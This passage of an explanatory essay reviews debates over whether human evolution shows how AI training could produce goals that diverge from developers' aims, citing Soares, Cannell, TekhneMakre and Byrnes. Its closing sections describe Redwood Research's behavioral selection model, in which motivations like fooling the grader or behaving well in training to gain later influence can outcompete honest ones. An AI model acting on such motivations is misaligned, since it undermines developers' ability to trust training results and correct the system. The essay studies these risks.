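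Soares's claim about AI uses the higher standard. He thinks the future would not be particularly good if an AI system's goals included goodness only in the way that human goals include genetic fitness. Human survival doesn't refute this. He expects a powerful system to find ways to get what it wants without the part its makers cared about, as people do with contraception.

### Can a predicted future count as evidence?

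Cannell's critics expect humans to do much worse by evolution's measure in the future, when people might upload their minds to computers or replace DNA with a sturdier molecule. Cannell dismisses such forecasts as circular, as he did TekhneMakre's claim that human growth is temporary. He cites Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction in which beliefs change only when new observations arrive.

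One critic answered that if developers looked inside an AI system and found it planning to kill them, that would be strong evidence of danger even though everyone was still alive. Cannell agreed, because the developers would have observed the plan rather than predicted it. The critic then pointed out that people who openly intend to give up their biological bodies at the first opportunity can also be observed. TekhneMakre makes the same argument in the dialogue.

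What people now say they want seems to be evidence about what they would do, although a prediction that humans will abandon DNA isn't evidence for itself. It is unclear how strong the evidence from people's wishes is. Cannell notes that his critics are sampling their acquaintances, and that opinions from 1900 would have been a poor guide to 2023. He also thinks most people who hope to move beyond biology would hate to see biological life end. His own wishes were mixed. When he wrote that "we'd hope" for some decoupling from genetic fitness eventually, his critics asked whether that hope was itself misalignment. He conceded that he was somewhat misaligned if fitness meant literal DNA molecules, but not completely, since he was having children.

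His historical evidence also can't show how people will behave once they have options that nobody has had before. One commenter asked him to choose between two possibilities. In World A, human drives lead to reproduction only while people have limited power and conditions are fairly similar to those in which the drives evolved. In World B, the drives keep leading to reproduction however much conditions change. Both worlds could easily have produced eight billion people by now, because nobody has yet had the option of living without DNA, so the headcount does little to show which one we live in. It is still some evidence for World B, since farming and cities changed human life enormously and a fragile set of drives might already have failed.

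Birth rates provide some evidence about newer conditions. A commenter put the world average at 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 needed for a stable population, with many rich countries below that. Optimists reply that selection will correct any shortfall, because people who love having children will outnumber the rest. Suppose such people are 1% of the population now, that the trait passes reliably from parent to child, and that they have 20% more children than everyone else. Reaching half the population would take them

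ln 99 / ln 1.2 ≈ 25 generations,

or more than 600 years. The correction works only if reproduction still depends on genes for that long. Critics expect technology to change that sooner, and there is no way to settle the matter in advance.

### Claims that need no verdict on human success

By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had a version of his argument that doesn't depend on how well humans have done. It builds on his comparison of evolution to a chip-layout program, which has no preferences about the long-run future. He calls such preferences an agent-utility function. A person can have one, such as a wish for a galaxy full of people making art, but evolution doesn't.

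He then defines two kinds of misalignment. In *values-misalignment*, one agent makes another that goes on to trample the first agent's goals. Evolution isn't an agent, so humans can't be misaligned with it in this sense. In *selection-misalignment*, a powerful process selects for X and produces an agent that plans strategically for a different goal, Y. Pursuing Y also produced X in the conditions where selection took place, but outside them the agent can pursue Y to the detriment of X. TekhneMakre claims that both individual humans and humanity as a whole are selection-misaligned with the evolution of their own lineage.

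Developers could face both kinds of misalignment at once. They act as a selection process when they choose day to day which changes to keep, but unlike evolution they also have goals for the long-run future, so a selection-misaligned system could become values-misaligned with them. TekhneMakre's example is an AI trained to imitate people. He expects that an exceptionally good imitator would eventually become an agent with some goal other than imitation.

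This revision makes Cannell's headcount irrelevant, because a population of any size could consist of people who pursue Y. It also weakens the claim. Selection-misalignment means only that Y differs from X, by any amount and whether or not the difference will do any harm. Soares had already accepted that evolution can't want anything, but he doesn't find this comforting. A powerful AI system might likewise conclude that human wishes are too confused to count as clear goals.

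In the comments on Cannell's post, Byrnes split the debate into four claims about a learning algorithm that rewards X:

1. The trained system won't *necessarily* want X explicitly.
2. The trained system *can't* want X explicitly.
3. If developers take no special care, the system will fail catastrophically to achieve X at all, with some probability that each person fills in.
4. If the system explicitly wants Y, which differs from X but correlates with it, the system will end up producing lots of X.

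Byrnes considers the first claim true, and humans are an example. Most people have never heard of inclusive genetic fitness, and many who have heard of it still don't donate eggs or sperm. A stronger version of the claim covers systems that understand X well and know that rewards for X produced them. People who have studied evolution seem to be the only real example so far.

The second claim is false, because someone probably does want to maximise their genetic fitness. Cannell disputes even the first claim. He thinks people have always wanted reproductive success as explicitly as a brain can, and that it is unfair to require them to have a concept that biologists introduced only in 1964. His objection is reasonable for the Sumerian, but not for a modern biologist who understands the concept and still feels no urge to donate.

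The disagreement over risk concerns the third claim. Byrnes guesses that Soares would put the probability at 90% or more. Byrnes himself says maybe 50% for the kind of AI he expects, and he refuses to give a number for learning algorithms in general. He agrees with Cannell that people today are far from failing catastrophically to reproduce, but he thinks evolution differs too much from AI training for us to infer much about the probability from that.

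Cannell's optimism depends on something like the fourth claim. The Sumerian's love of his family was about as close to genetic fitness as anyone could expect, but that supports optimism only if a close proxy keeps producing what it stands in for. Byrnes thinks this depends on X, Y and the details of the algorithm. He also expects many spectacular failures from Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being reliable when people optimize hard for it. A more powerful system has more ways to optimize, because it can invent technology and rearrange its surroundings until X and Y no longer coincide.

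### Which measure resembles what developers want?

In a 2025 review of this debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes imagines a demigod called Ev in place of evolution. Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. Since average relative fitness is fixed, she wants each person to be close to the highest fitness they could have while everyone else stays the same. Her design goal is therefore the same as the individual test.

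Ev can't directly make people want fitness, so she installs an aversion to pain, a taste for sugar and other sensible drives. She tests her humans in Africa, finds that they work well, and leaves them alone until 2025. When she returns, people are using Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them and hormonal birth control to switch off their fertility. They explore video games instead of the landscape. Many modern inventions, from ice cream to virtual friends, satisfy people's drives more directly than anything in the test environment did.

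Byrnes thinks it is pointless to ask whether Ev is pleased. She is fictional, and many different goals fit the humans she designed, just as many targets fit the history of real selection. But she would be surprised under any of those goals. His lesson for AI is that developers may be equally surprised by what their systems end up caring about.

Developers, unlike Ev, are real people, so a storyteller can't decide what they approve of. They mostly want an absolute result. For them, a medicine that helps everybody equally is a great success, and extinction is the worst possible outcome. Allele frequency can't measure either, so population size is the better model of what developers want. It is still crude, because a miserable population gets the same score as a happy one of equal size.

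Developers can also supervise their systems, while Ev was absent for 100,000 years. They can test a system before release, inspect its internal workings and check its behaviour while it runs. Byrnes takes this difference seriously. A commenter on his review added that AI systems learn from an enormous record of human writing about right and wrong, far more detailed than Ev's handful of drives. Byrnes expects supervision to get harder once systems can produce new ideas, judge them and build on them without people, because they would then keep encountering options that nobody considered during testing. He leans towards pessimism but isn't certain.

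Training can favour motivations other than those developers want, and relative fitness is the better guide to which ones it favours. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the idea in its *behavioral selection model*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out in 2025. The model treats motivations somewhat as population genetics treats alleles. A motivation is fit if it leads to behaviour that causes training to keep or strengthen it. Three kinds of motivation can be very fit. The first is a desire for reward, or for selection itself. The second is an unrelated long-term goal that leads a system to behave well in training so as to gain influence later. The third is a patchwork of narrower drives that together earn high reward, and human drives most resemble this kind.

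All three can look the same during training, so knowing what training rewards isn't enough to predict which one a system will have. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore also consider which motivations a training process is likely to produce, for instance because they are simpler.

The equation for one generation of selection shows why relative fitness matters here. Suppose that a motivation to do tasks honestly earns an average reward of 0.80, a motivation to fool the grader earns 0.88, and each round of training multiplies a motivation's influence in proportion to its reward. Real training is messier, but many common methods do compare each attempt with an average. The motivation to fool the grader has a 10% advantage, like gene A, so it goes from 1% of the influence to 99% in the same 96 rounds. Doubling both rewards would not change this. Developers would have to reward honest work at least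 as much as cheating. If they watched only the average reward, they would see it rise from 0.80 to 0.88 and might well think that training was succeeding.
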